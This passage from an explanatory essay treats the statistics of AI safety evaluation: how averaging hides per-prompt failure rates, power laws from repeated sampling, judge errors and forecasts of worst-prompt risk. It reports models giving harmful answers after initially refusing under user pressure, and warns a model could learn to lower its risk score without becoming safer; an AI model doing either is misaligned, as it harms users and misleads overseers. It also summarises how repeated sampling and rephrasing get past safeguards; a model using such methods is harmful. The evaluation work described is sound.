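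Averaging exponential curves can produce a power law. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* gives a general proof that starts from an exponential curve for each student, whose chance of error after study time t is e^(−μt). For example, if the learning rates μ follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the average chance of error is 1/(1 + t). Each student's chance of error falls by a constant fraction per unit of time, but study time must eventually roughly double to halve the class average.

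This distortion can be small. In simulations where people's rates vary moderately and at random around a common value, the averaged curve usually still fits an exponential better than a power law. The power law's fit improves relative to the exponential's when rates differ greatly, for example between the first and third lists in a memory experiment. It also improves when scores are noisy and can't go below zero, so some apparent power laws could arise without averaging.

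In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort compared the power law and the exponential law on individual people's data. They concluded that the exponential described practice best and attributed the power law's popularity to averaged data. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, a later paper with Evans, they observe that both laws assume people's gains in speed shrink steadily with practice, which is sometimes clearly not the case. In most of the types of experiment they examined, the data supported a delayed exponential, which allows for slow improvement at first.

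Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, found a different pattern in 25,280 individual curves, each with 500 measurements of performance on a cognitive task. Several power laws joined end to end fitted these curves significantly better than a single power law, even after a correction for the extra complexity. Performance dropped briefly at each join and then usually rose above its earlier level, as might happen when someone changes strategy. This counts against the idea that individuals follow one smooth power law, though it doesn't favour the exponential. The case against inferring the individual law from the averaged curve is therefore stronger than the case for any particular replacement.

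### Molenaar's conditions

Peter Molenaar generalized the problem in 2004, using a concept from physics called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the statistics of many individuals at one moment match those of one individual over a long time. For psychological data, Molenaar gave two conditions, both of which must hold:

- Homogeneity: every individual follows the same statistical process.
- Stationarity: the statistical properties of that process, such as its mean and variance, don't change over time.

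Learning fails the second condition by definition, since the mean changes. People differ enough that many stable traits fail the first.

If we apply these conditions to prompts, Model A from the first section meets both, because its failure rate is 1% whether an evaluator runs the whole benchmark once or repeats any single prompt many times. Model B's failure probabilities are just as stable, but no single prompt has a 1% failure rate, so it doesn't meet the homogeneity condition.

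Learning is easier to rule out in AI evaluation than in psychology. A rat's tenth trial comes after nine chances to learn, whereas a language model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier attempts starts each response from the same state. If its failure rate appears to change over independent attempts at the same prompts, learning can't be the reason. This doesn't apply within a conversation, where each turn adds text that the model reads before replying.

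### Survival over repeated attempts

Say that a prompt survives k attempts if none of the k responses is a failure. When responses are independent, a prompt with failure probability p survives with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ,

which is an exponential in k. By Estes's rule, its shape won't survive averaging over prompts with different values of p.

Suppose p is spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The average survival is the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). This is a power law for large k. To find how often the survivors fail next, divide the share that fails on attempt k + 1 by the share still surviving after attempt k:

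[1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2)] / [1/(k + 1)] = 1/(k + 2).

The next table compares this with a model that has p = 0.5 on every prompt and therefore the same average score.

| Attempts so far | Surviving, all p = 0.5 | Surviving, p uniform | Survivors that fail next, p uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 20% | 17% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 99 | effectively 0% | 1% | 1.0% |

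In the last column, the failure rate falls from 50% to 1% even though p is constant for every prompt, so the model is not becoming safer. The rate falls because the prompts with high p fail early and leave the group, and the remaining prompts are increasingly those that were safe from the beginning.

Demographers call this a selection effect. In a 1985 article, James Vaupel and Anatoli Yashin showed that a population's death rate can change very differently from any individual's risk, because the frailest members tend to die first. In one of their examples, the rate at which former prisoners reoffend falls with time since release. The rate could fall without anyone reforming if some never reoffend and the others do so at a constant rate.

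They also warned that such patterns can lead to bad policy. An AI developer could make that mistake when checking a fix. Suppose half the prompts in a set have p = 0.5, the other half have p = 0.01, and a fix halves p for all of them. A test team removes each prompt from the set after its first failure.

| Safe responses so far | Failure rate of remaining prompts, before the fix | After the fix |
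|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Among prompts that have produced five safe responses, the repaired model fails twice as often as the old one, even though each prompt is half as likely to cause a failure as before. This happens because 24% of the bad prompts produce no failure in five attempts on the repaired model, compared with 3% on the old one. A team that looked only at its sixth round of testing would therefore reject a good fix.

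The same records can also make the model appear to be getting worse. If p is uniform, 9.1% of the prompts with no failures in nine attempts fail on the tenth, so anyone who followed only those prompts would see their failure rate jump from zero to 9.1%. Both errors disappear if the team collects new responses to the full original set in every round, including the prompts that have already failed.

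### Why repeated sampling gives power laws

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the averaging effect in real data from language models. They started from two 2024 studies, one by Brown and colleagues on solving mathematics problems and one by Hughes and colleagues on obtaining harmful answers. Both studies gave models many attempts at each prompt and counted a prompt as a success if any attempt succeeded. For harmful requests, a success means that the model's safeguards failed. Here, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, whether the result is a correct solution or a harmful answer.

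Each study found that, for most models, the average success rate after k attempts followed

−log(average success rate) ≈ ak^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model and type of task. When the success rate is close to 100%, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share of prompts that still haven't succeeded. So the studies had found a power law for surviving prompts, even though independent attempts should give an exponential on each one.

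Schaeffer and colleagues explain the difference by the number of prompts with p close to zero. Their first theorem concerns the density of p, which describes how thickly prompts are spread over its possible values. If the density near zero is approximately Cp^(b−1), then for large k

−log(average success rate) ≈ CΓ(b)k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Their second theorem is the converse. If the average follows a power law with exponent b, then under mild conditions the density near zero must have that form.

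A rough argument shows why. After k attempts, nearly all prompts with p well above 1/k have succeeded, while most of those with p well below 1/k have not. The share remaining is therefore close to the share with p below 1/k. With a density of Cp^(b−1), that share is (C/b)k^(−b), which differs from the theorem only in the constant. For the uniform distribution, b and C are both 1, and the theorem gives 1/k, which is close to the exact result of 1/(k + 1) for large k.

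The exponent b determines how quickly extra attempts reduce the share of remaining prompts. Halving that share takes about twice as many attempts if b is 1, but four times as many if b is 0.5, because a smaller b means that more prompts have p very close to zero. If no prompt has p below some positive minimum, the average falls roughly exponentially instead.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 159 harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench. They used data from Pythia, a family of open models, for the mathematics problems, and from versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 for the harmful requests. On each individual prompt, the curve fell exponentially. This may be a weaker test than it seems, because evaluators usually estimate the chance of success within k attempts from the total number of successes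 in a larger sample, and that calculation gives a nearly exponential curve even if the attempts weren't independent.

The evidence about the distribution of p is more informative. For the models whose averages followed a power law, the number of prompts rose toward p = 0 as the theorem requires. The same explanation also covers the one model that did not follow a power law, which makes it more convincing. In the earlier study, the average for this model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, changed faster than any power law would allow. All 159 requests succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so it lacked the group of very resistant prompts that would have slowed the change in its average.

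The theorems describe a continuous distribution, but a benchmark has a finite number of prompts. With 128 problems, the power law can hold only over a limited range of k. Eventually the hardest solvable problem accounts for almost all of the remaining average failure rate, which then falls exponentially. If some problems are impossible for the model, the curve levels off at their share. Model B is an extreme case, since no number of attempts succeeds on 99% of its prompts.

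### Forecasting from the distribution

Researchers usually forecast success with more attempts by plotting the average against k on logarithmic axes and extending a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the values of p and calculate the future average from it. Many prompts show no successes, which makes their p hard to estimate. If a prompt has none in 1,000 attempts, its p could be zero, one in a million or one in 2,000. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore choose the distribution so that the predicted share of prompts in this lowest range matches the observed share, without estimating p for each of those prompts.

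They tested both methods on synthetic data with a known exponent. Fitting the distribution gave about one tenth of the other method's relative error, or the same accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. It performed well even when they assumed the wrong family of distributions. On the real data, the two methods gave similar exponents when both used every available attempt, and they agreed more closely for mathematics than for harmful requests. Nobody knows the true exponent for real models, so the large gain in accuracy has been shown only on synthetic data. The exponent depends on the most resistant prompts, so it does little to help forecast the worst ones, which are at the opposite end of the distribution.

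### Smooth progress from jagged tasks

Every attempt starts afresh in repeated sampling, but an AI agent working on one long task can learn from its earlier mistakes, so its individual performance may really change during the run. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, tracks such agents on 134 tasks in areas such as science, software engineering, formal mathematics and games. The team gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three separate 12-hour runs at each task. The agents could test their own work and submit it to a hidden grader for feedback.

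Individual tasks produced very different curves. Some rose steadily, some stayed flat for hours before a sudden breakthrough, and some went backwards. But the average over all 134 tasks closely followed a log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

Here S_max is the upper limit the average would approach, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that, and β determines how steeply it rises. For each of the five models, the fit accounted for at least 99.7% of the variance in the averaged curve. A fit to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining 5.5 to within one point on a 100-point scale.

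The ByteDance team states that the law holds for a population of tasks but not for individual tasks. The error of the fit fell steadily as they averaged over more tasks, from one to all 134. They chose tasks that allow long, continuous improvement and have a ceiling no current agent could reach, so the result may not apply to short tasks or ones that agents can finish. It held in smaller tests of longer runs, with 80 tasks for 28 hours and 18 tasks for 72 hours.

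The curve is smooth partly because the log-sigmoid describes the best score so far, which can't fall when an agent later spoils its own work. The data clearly favour an S shape, but despite the log-sigmoid's close fit, they hardly distinguish it from other S-shaped curves. Its typical error was 0.390 points, compared with 0.398 to 0.404 for three other S-shaped curves and 0.717 for a straight line in log time.

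Estes's rule gives another reason to treat the law as an approximation. The ByteDance team fitted a separate log-sigmoid to each of six families of tasks, and the curves had visibly different shapes. Because t_mid and β both enter the formula in ways the rule doesn't allow, an average of different log-sigmoids isn't generally a log-sigmoid. The law therefore can't hold exactly for both every family and the whole benchmark.

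*EdgeBench* explains the shape by proposing that each task consists of many small units of score, and that unlocking some units helps an agent unlock others. The simplest version assumes that every unlocked unit helps equally with every locked one. The share of the score gained so far, x, then grows in log time at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), because progress requires both unlocked units and units left to unlock. Solving that equation gives the log-sigmoid.

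However, a different process can give the same average. Suppose each task jumps once from zero to its full score. The average at time t is then the share of tasks that have already jumped. If the logarithms of the jump times follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal, that share is exactly a log-sigmoid. We can't tell from the averaged curve which process is at work, so the proposed mechanism needs support from the individual curves. The distinction hardly matters for forecasting the benchmark average, but the average is little help in predicting when an agent will solve a particular task.

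### Following single conversations

Machine-learning researchers have long distinguished some of these levels. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews curves that plot a model's performance against the amount of training data. It distinguishes the curve for one training set, the average over many training sets, and the average over many problems. It finds that the curves have no universal shape and that some show performance getting worse with more data. But few studies have plotted results for single prompts over the course of training or for single conversations turn by turn, and the closest recent examples still rely mostly on averages.

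The nearest study is *CONTEXTECHO* (2026), in which Ding, Yu and colleagues collected 57 real working sessions with coding agents, ranging from 28 to 2,484 user messages, to study persona drift. For example, a model that says in a new chat that it has no preferences may name Python as its favourite language after hours of coding. The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked an unrelated question in the copy and discarded it afterwards, so that the measurement couldn't affect the rest of the session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far it kept the style of an assistant. Drift is the difference between this score and the score after meaningless filler text of the same length.

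In the test of all 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced points and then declined slightly, whereas it should have grown if it built up with every message. In a closer test of the beginning of one long session, some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Averaging over those models would produce a gradual slide like that of the simulated learners.

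The early onset across all sessions can't be converted to a number of messages, because the points are evenly spaced within each session, and a tenth of a session ranges from about three messages in the shortest to about 250 in the longest. The size of the drift is also uncertain, though the ranking of models was more stable. The main judge's scores gave an average drift of 0.165 points across the 57 sessions, but the five judges' averages differed in sign, and the combined score from two of them was indistinguishable from zero.

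Ding and colleagues also examined compaction, in which the software condenses a long session to make room for more text. Drift changed by an average of −0.03 points over 169 compactions, and they conclude that compaction neither resets nor amplifies drift to a meaningful degree. This is convincing for the average effect, but some compactions may have reduced drift while others increased it, as happened about equally often for four Anthropic models in one session.

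Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, measured change over much shorter conversations. They asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in seven-turn conversations with one open model, OLMo-2-32b. Each turn introduced another risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt. The participants judged 829 replies. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the person to keep talking, contrary to clinical guidelines.

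Selection probably doesn't explain the trend, because the design called for all seven turns regardless of the model's replies. But the statistical analysis estimated one trend in log odds for all conversations, allowing for differences between participants and between the scripted statements. That trend could arise if the model withdraws a little at each turn, or if it withdraws abruptly at a turn that varies between conversations. If the withdrawal is abrupt, a developer could investigate what the client had just said, but a gradual decline would leave no particular turn to investigate. Seven yes-or-no judgments aren't enough to distinguish the two patterns in a single conversation, but an evaluator could copy the conversation at each turn, as Ding and colleagues did, and sample many replies from the same point.

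## How the spread of failures across prompts changes risk

At the same average failure rate, failures concentrated on a few prompts can be more dangerous than failures spread evenly, less dangerous, or equally dangerous, depending on how people use the model. Models A and B from the first section are an example. Model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest.

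### One-off requests

Suppose n people each send one prompt, drawn independently from the distribution that the evaluator tested. Every query then fails with probability m, the average failure rate, however the failures are spread over prompts. The chance of at least one failure in n queries is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

For 100 queries and m = 0.01, the chance of at least one failure is 63% for both models, and each produces one failure on average. For unrelated requests like these, the average failure rate is enough to estimate the risk, provided it is weighted to match the traffic mix.

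On a random list of 100 prompts with one response each, both models have a 63% chance of at least one failure. For model B, this is the chance that the list contains one of its bad prompts. Once we know which prompts people will send, the risks differ. Model A's chance of at least one failure is still 63%, but model B's is 100% if the list contains a bad prompt and zero if it doesn't.

### Repeated requests

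The any-of-k failure rate is the share of prompts that fail at least once when each is tried k times. A prompt with failure probability p fails at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With k = 100, 63% of model A's prompts fail at least once, compared with 1% of model B's.

The uneven spread therefore gives the lower rate, and this is true in general. Over 100 tries, raising p from 0 to 1% raises a prompt's chance of failing at least once by 63 percentage points, but raising it from 1% to 2% adds only another 23. When a function flattens out like this, its average value can't exceed its value at the average, which is a case of Jensen's inequality:

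mean of [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ.

Worst-prompt risk, the highest p among the prompts considered, is 1% for model A and 100% for model B. An evaluator who reports it will conclude that B is far more dangerous than A, the opposite of what they would conclude from the any-of-100 rate.

If an evaluator tries 10,000 prompts 100 times each, both models fail about 10,000 times. Model A's failures are spread over about 6,300 prompts, while model B's are all on the same 100.

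### Which patterns of use make the spread matter

The same arithmetic applies to users who stay on one topic. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 requests, and model B fails on every request about one topic, which makes up 1% of the total. If everyone sends a random mix, about 630 people will see at least one failure with either model. If each person asks about only one topic, about 630 people will still see a failure with model A, but only 10 will with model B, and every request those 10 people send will fail.

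Which outcome is worse depends on how harm builds up. If the first failure does all the damage, such as when a model reveals a password, model A is worse because it affects more people. If the damage grows with repetition, such as when someone follows wrong medical advice every day, model B may be worse. Only about one in 13 million of model A's users would see ten or more failures in 100 requests.

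The spread also matters when people search for prompts that make a model fail. Someone who tries a different prompt each time needs 100 attempts on average to find a first failure in either model. With model B, that person can then repeat the failing prompt or share it with others, who don't need to search. Getting ten failures takes about 1,000 attempts with model A and 109 with model B. A failure that happens every time is also easier for the developer to reproduce and fix.

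The spread of failures can also affect expected harm when severity varies across prompts. The expected harm from one query is the mean of p × s, where p is the probability of failure on a prompt and s is the severity of that failure. If s is the same for every prompt, expected harm depends only on the average failure rate, m. If s is proportional to p, expected harm is proportional to the mean of p², which equals m² plus the variance of p. By that measure, model B is 100 times as harmful as model A.

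| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a failure in 100 one-off requests | 63% | 63% |
| Prompts that fail at least once in 100 tries | 63% | 1% |
| Worst-prompt risk | 1% | 100% |
| Average attempts needed to get ten failures | 1,000 | 109 |
| Mean of p² | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

It is unclear whether severity rises with p. In Larsen's experiment, a model often complied with requests for copyrighted text but was very consistent on requests about self-harm. If developers train models hardest against the most dangerous requests, severity will fall as p rises, and a plain average will make a model look more harmful than it is.

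### How temperature changes the any-of-k rate

Chouldechova and colleagues found a case where the average stayed mostly flat while the any-of-k rate changed. They gave 100 harmful requests to two sizes of Llama 2 under 49 combinations of sampling settings, and collected 49 responses to each request under each combination. The average rate of harmful responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful response in 49 rose with temperature.

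As noted in the first section, p fell for many requests as the temperature increased, but rose from almost zero for others. These invented figures show why that matters.

| | Lower temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| p on 20 of the requests | 100% | 80% |
| p on the other 80 | 0% | 5% |
| Average | 20% | 20% |
| Any-of-49 rate | 20% | 94% |

The higher temperature makes the spread more even, which by Jensen's inequality raises the any-of-k rate. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 80 requests whose p rose from 0 to 5%, since a request with p = 5% has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

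The experiment grew out of a misleading comparison in an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. That study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. Its own figure was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the rival's was based on one response. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures can't show which method is better.

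They also found that sampling unmodified requests 50 times at a high temperature gave a success rate of 83% on one Llama 2 model. A large comparison of 17 jailbreaks had reported 88% for the best one on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent power of some jailbreaks comes from the number of attempts.

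The name "Top-1" can mislead because some studies use it for the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack works, and others for the success rate of the single variant that works best overall. If one variant works on half of the requests and another on the other half, the result is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

### What repeated sampling finds

Measurements on real models show that failures are usually spread unevenly across prompts. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested two small open models on 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench, first with five responses per prompt and then in a separate run with 150.

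| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, run of 5 | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, run of 150 | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe response in 5 | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe response in 150 | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| The same, if every prompt had the average p | over 99.9% | 61% |

Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average, which hardly changed between runs. But they missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail and more than two thirds of those on which Gemma could. The last row, calculated from the averages, shows that both models are much closer to model B than to model A. They still differ from B, whose share of failing prompts would be the same in both runs.

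Broadwater and Broadwater could partly predict which prompts would fail after passing the first run. They trained a predictor on the prompts' wording and the first run's results, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25% of Qwen's later failures and 19% of Gemma's. Prompts similar to ones that had already failed were more likely to fail later, so an evaluator who can draw only a limited number of samples can find more failures by choosing which prompts to sample again.

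In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, and compared the results with a single response under greedy decoding (temperature zero).

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
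| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the increase may come from changing the temperature to 1 for the repeated responses. All five models are also small and open, so the percentages don't apply to the leading commercial ones.

Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after about 1,000 responses per request. The ranking can reverse like this when one model fails often on a few requests and another fails rarely on many. Suppose one model fails half the time on 5% of requests and never on the rest, while another fails 0.1% of the time on 70% of requests. With one response per request, the first model fails on 2.5% of requests and the second on 0.07%. With 1,000 responses per request, the figures are 5% and 44%. Both rankings are correct for their number of responses,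 so a developer should choose a number that resembles real use.

As k grows, the any-of-k rate can approach 100% according to the power law described in the previous section. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) also derives this power law for values of p that follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

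Drawing 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. It samples from an altered distribution in which the event is more common, and weights each result by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of p. Their estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For the smallest values of p, they had no reliable direct measurement to compare with.

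### The same request in different words

Each of these probabilities applies to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards, and found that p often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated p rose from about one in a million in the original wording to 19% in the worst rewrite, and Qwen's rose from 0.02% to 45%. The 19% and 45% figures are each the highest of 25 estimates, so chance may exaggerate them a little, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers in fewer attempts.

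A low p for one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model handles the request safely. If 25 people sent Phi-4 the original wording of that request, the chance that any of them would get a harmful answer would be about 0.002%, but it would be at least 19% if each person sent a different one of the 25 rewrites.

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) found similar unevenness in two larger models. The study took about 65 harmful requests that each model had at first refused and tried 25 rephrasings of each request.

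| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasings that got a full or partial answer | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Requests with at least one such rephrasing | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| The same, if every request had the average rate | 67% | 74% |

The failures affected fewer requests than the average alone would suggest, as Jensen's inequality predicts, but they still affected more than a quarter of the requests. The rate also varied with the kind of item requested, from 0% to 16% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 24% for GPT-4.1. Some rephrasings asked for a more general or abstract answer than the original did, so replies to them may have been less harmful.

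### Unstable refusals

Larsen's study of 876 harmful requests shows that a single response can misrepresent how a model usually responds to a request. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response's label matched the most common label for that request 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Using three responses raised agreement at temperature 1 to about 95%. Depending on the model, between 13% and 24% of requests received more than one label across five responses at temperature 1.

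Full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1, at 3.0% of responses, even though labels were less consistent there than at temperature zero. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature responses were too incoherent to count as compliance. An evaluator who looked only at the average compliance rate might conclude that a high temperature makes these models safer.

The share of requests with more than one label is a kind of any-of-k rate, because it can only rise as an evaluator collects more responses. Such shares are therefore not comparable between studies that used different numbers of responses. The instability was also concentrated in certain topics. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses have the same label, and 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material met that definition.

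*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed when the researchers reran the same test, even under greedy decoding, but that the changes almost cancelled out in the average.

A model can also refuse a request at first, then comply later in the same conversation when the user keeps pressing. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools over many steps, measures how often a model carries out a dangerous request it initially refused. The rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3.

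The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ doesn't apply to such conversations, because p can change after every turn. The rate of initial refusals is also a poor guide to how often a model later gives way. Opus refused at first in 76% of cases and gave way in 8% of those, while GPT-4o refused at first in 57% of cases and gave way in more than a quarter of them.

### How repetition magnifies judging errors

Most of these studies use an AI judge to label the responses, and any-of-k rates are very sensitive to its mistakes. Suppose a judge catches every real failure but also randomly labels 1% of safe responses as failures. The average failure rates of models A and B would both rise from 1% to about 2%, but their any-of-50 rates would rise much more.

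| Any-of-50 rate | True | According to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 39% | 63% |
| Model B | 1% | 40% |

The judge can wrongly fail a prompt by raising a false alarm on any one of its 50 responses. The distortion is largest for model B because 99% of its prompts never fail. If the judge instead wrongly flagged every response to 1% of model B's safe prompts and made no other mistakes, the any-of-50 rate would rise only from 1% to about 2%. An evaluator therefore needs to know how common a judge's errors are and whether they occur at random or repeat on the same prompts.

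In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) drew 100 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unmodified harmful requests, and found that the model's failure rate depended heavily on the scoring method. The model failed on 100% of the requests when scored by a test that only looks for common refusal phrases, 80% when scored by a trained classifier, and 50% when scored by a language model with detailed instructions. An informal check by one of the researchers gave about 42%. Some of the responses scored as harmful were incoherent text containing words from the request.

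The results of Angell and colleagues allow a rough check on random false alarms. If the judge had wrongly flagged even 0.002% of Olmo's safe responses at random, it would have flagged about 18% of requests after 10,000 responses each. That matches the entire observed rate, so the random false alarm rate on Olmo can't have been much higher. For Llama 3.1 8B, one false alarm in about 7,400 responses would produce the observed 74% without any real failures. False alarms probably don't explain all of that 74%, but validating a judge on a few hundred responses can't rule out errors that rare. A better safeguard is for people to read at least one flagged response for each prompt that counts as failed.

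Changing the judge can affect scores more than it affects the differences between conditions. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), replacing one judge with another raised the measured rate of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4% on the same responses from a Gemini model. The difference between two kinds of prompt changed much less, from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points.

A judge may make different mistakes on different models, which can distort a comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge reports failure rates of 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because its errors are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly missed failures on the second.

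### Forecasting the worst prompts

An evaluator may test a thousand prompts before release, while users send billions afterwards. The worst prompt in real use is then likely to be much worse than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues propose a way to forecast it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start from three measures of risk for n prompts:

- Worst-query risk is the highest p among the n prompts.
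- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p is above a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if each of the n prompts gets one response, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For 100 random prompts, model A has a worst-query risk of 1% and, with a threshold of 50%, a behaviour frequency of zero. Model B has a behaviour frequency of 1%, and its worst-query risk is 100% if the hundred include a bad prompt. Aggregate risk, averaged over random sets of 100 prompts, is 63% for both models because it describes one-off requests. It can be high even when every p is low, as it is for model A.

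The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It has five steps:

1. Estimate p for each of the test prompts.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. Among 1,000 prompts, the highest score has a rarity of about 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest about 1 in 100.
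4. Fit a straight line to the scores and the logarithm of their rarity.
5. Extend the line to a rarity of 1 in n, read off the score there, and convert it back to a probability.

A straight line on this scale means that −log p is multiplied by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the evaluator tests 1,000 prompts and forecasts the last two rows.

| Rarity | −log p | p |
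|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

The worst prompt in the test fails less than 2% of the time, but the worst of 100,000 is forecast to fail more than a third of the time. The same line gives the behaviour frequency. About one prompt in 10,000 will exceed a threshold of 14%. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate many random prompts, using measured values of p for ordinary prompts and forecast values for rarer ones.

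One test of the method used prompts that another model had written to obtain 19 kinds of dangerous information from Claude models. Forecasts of the worst-query risk among 90,000 prompts, based on 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, this fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

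The forecasts, made by fitting a line to the top ten scores, were too low only 34% of the time. Those from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time, evidently because ordinary prompts are a poor guide to the worst ones.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which researchers can calculate without sampling, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, the method predicted correctly 75% of the time whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

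### Why forecasts come out too high or too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse this method mathematically and identify several causes of error. One is a bias in how it assigns rarities, which usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 event, but its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,780. Scores therefore seem to rise faster with rarity than they do, and extending the line exaggerates the rise.

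A straight-line forecast will be too high if the highest scores level off as prompts get rarer, and too low if they climb more and more steeply.

The forecast will also be too low if the test contains no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. In the extreme case of Model B, a test of 100 random prompts has a 37% chance of including none of the bad ones. Every measured p is then zero, and no calculation on those results could reveal that some prompts fail every time. The method works only if some prompts fall between the safe ones and the worst ones, and if the trend in their scores extends to the worst ones.

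This problem seems serious for real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested. The results may differ from the earlier ones because Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for each topic in the same way, whereas real users write many different kinds of prompt, some very rare.

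Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method, training it so that its worst results follow a straight line more closely. This cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic messages. They warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so an evaluator should also check it with measurements not used in training.

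### When test prompts differ from real ones

All of these forecasts assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as real prompts. Small violations of this assumption change the average failure rate only slightly. If one request in a million is of a new kind on which the model always fails, the average rises by no more than one in a million. But worst-prompt risk rises to 100%, and a service with a billion requests a day would get about a thousand failures a day from the new kind alone. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme values, if the number of prompts is large enough.

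Successful forecasts can therefore depend on how the researchers chose the test set. Angell and colleagues forecast worst-case risk with the formula

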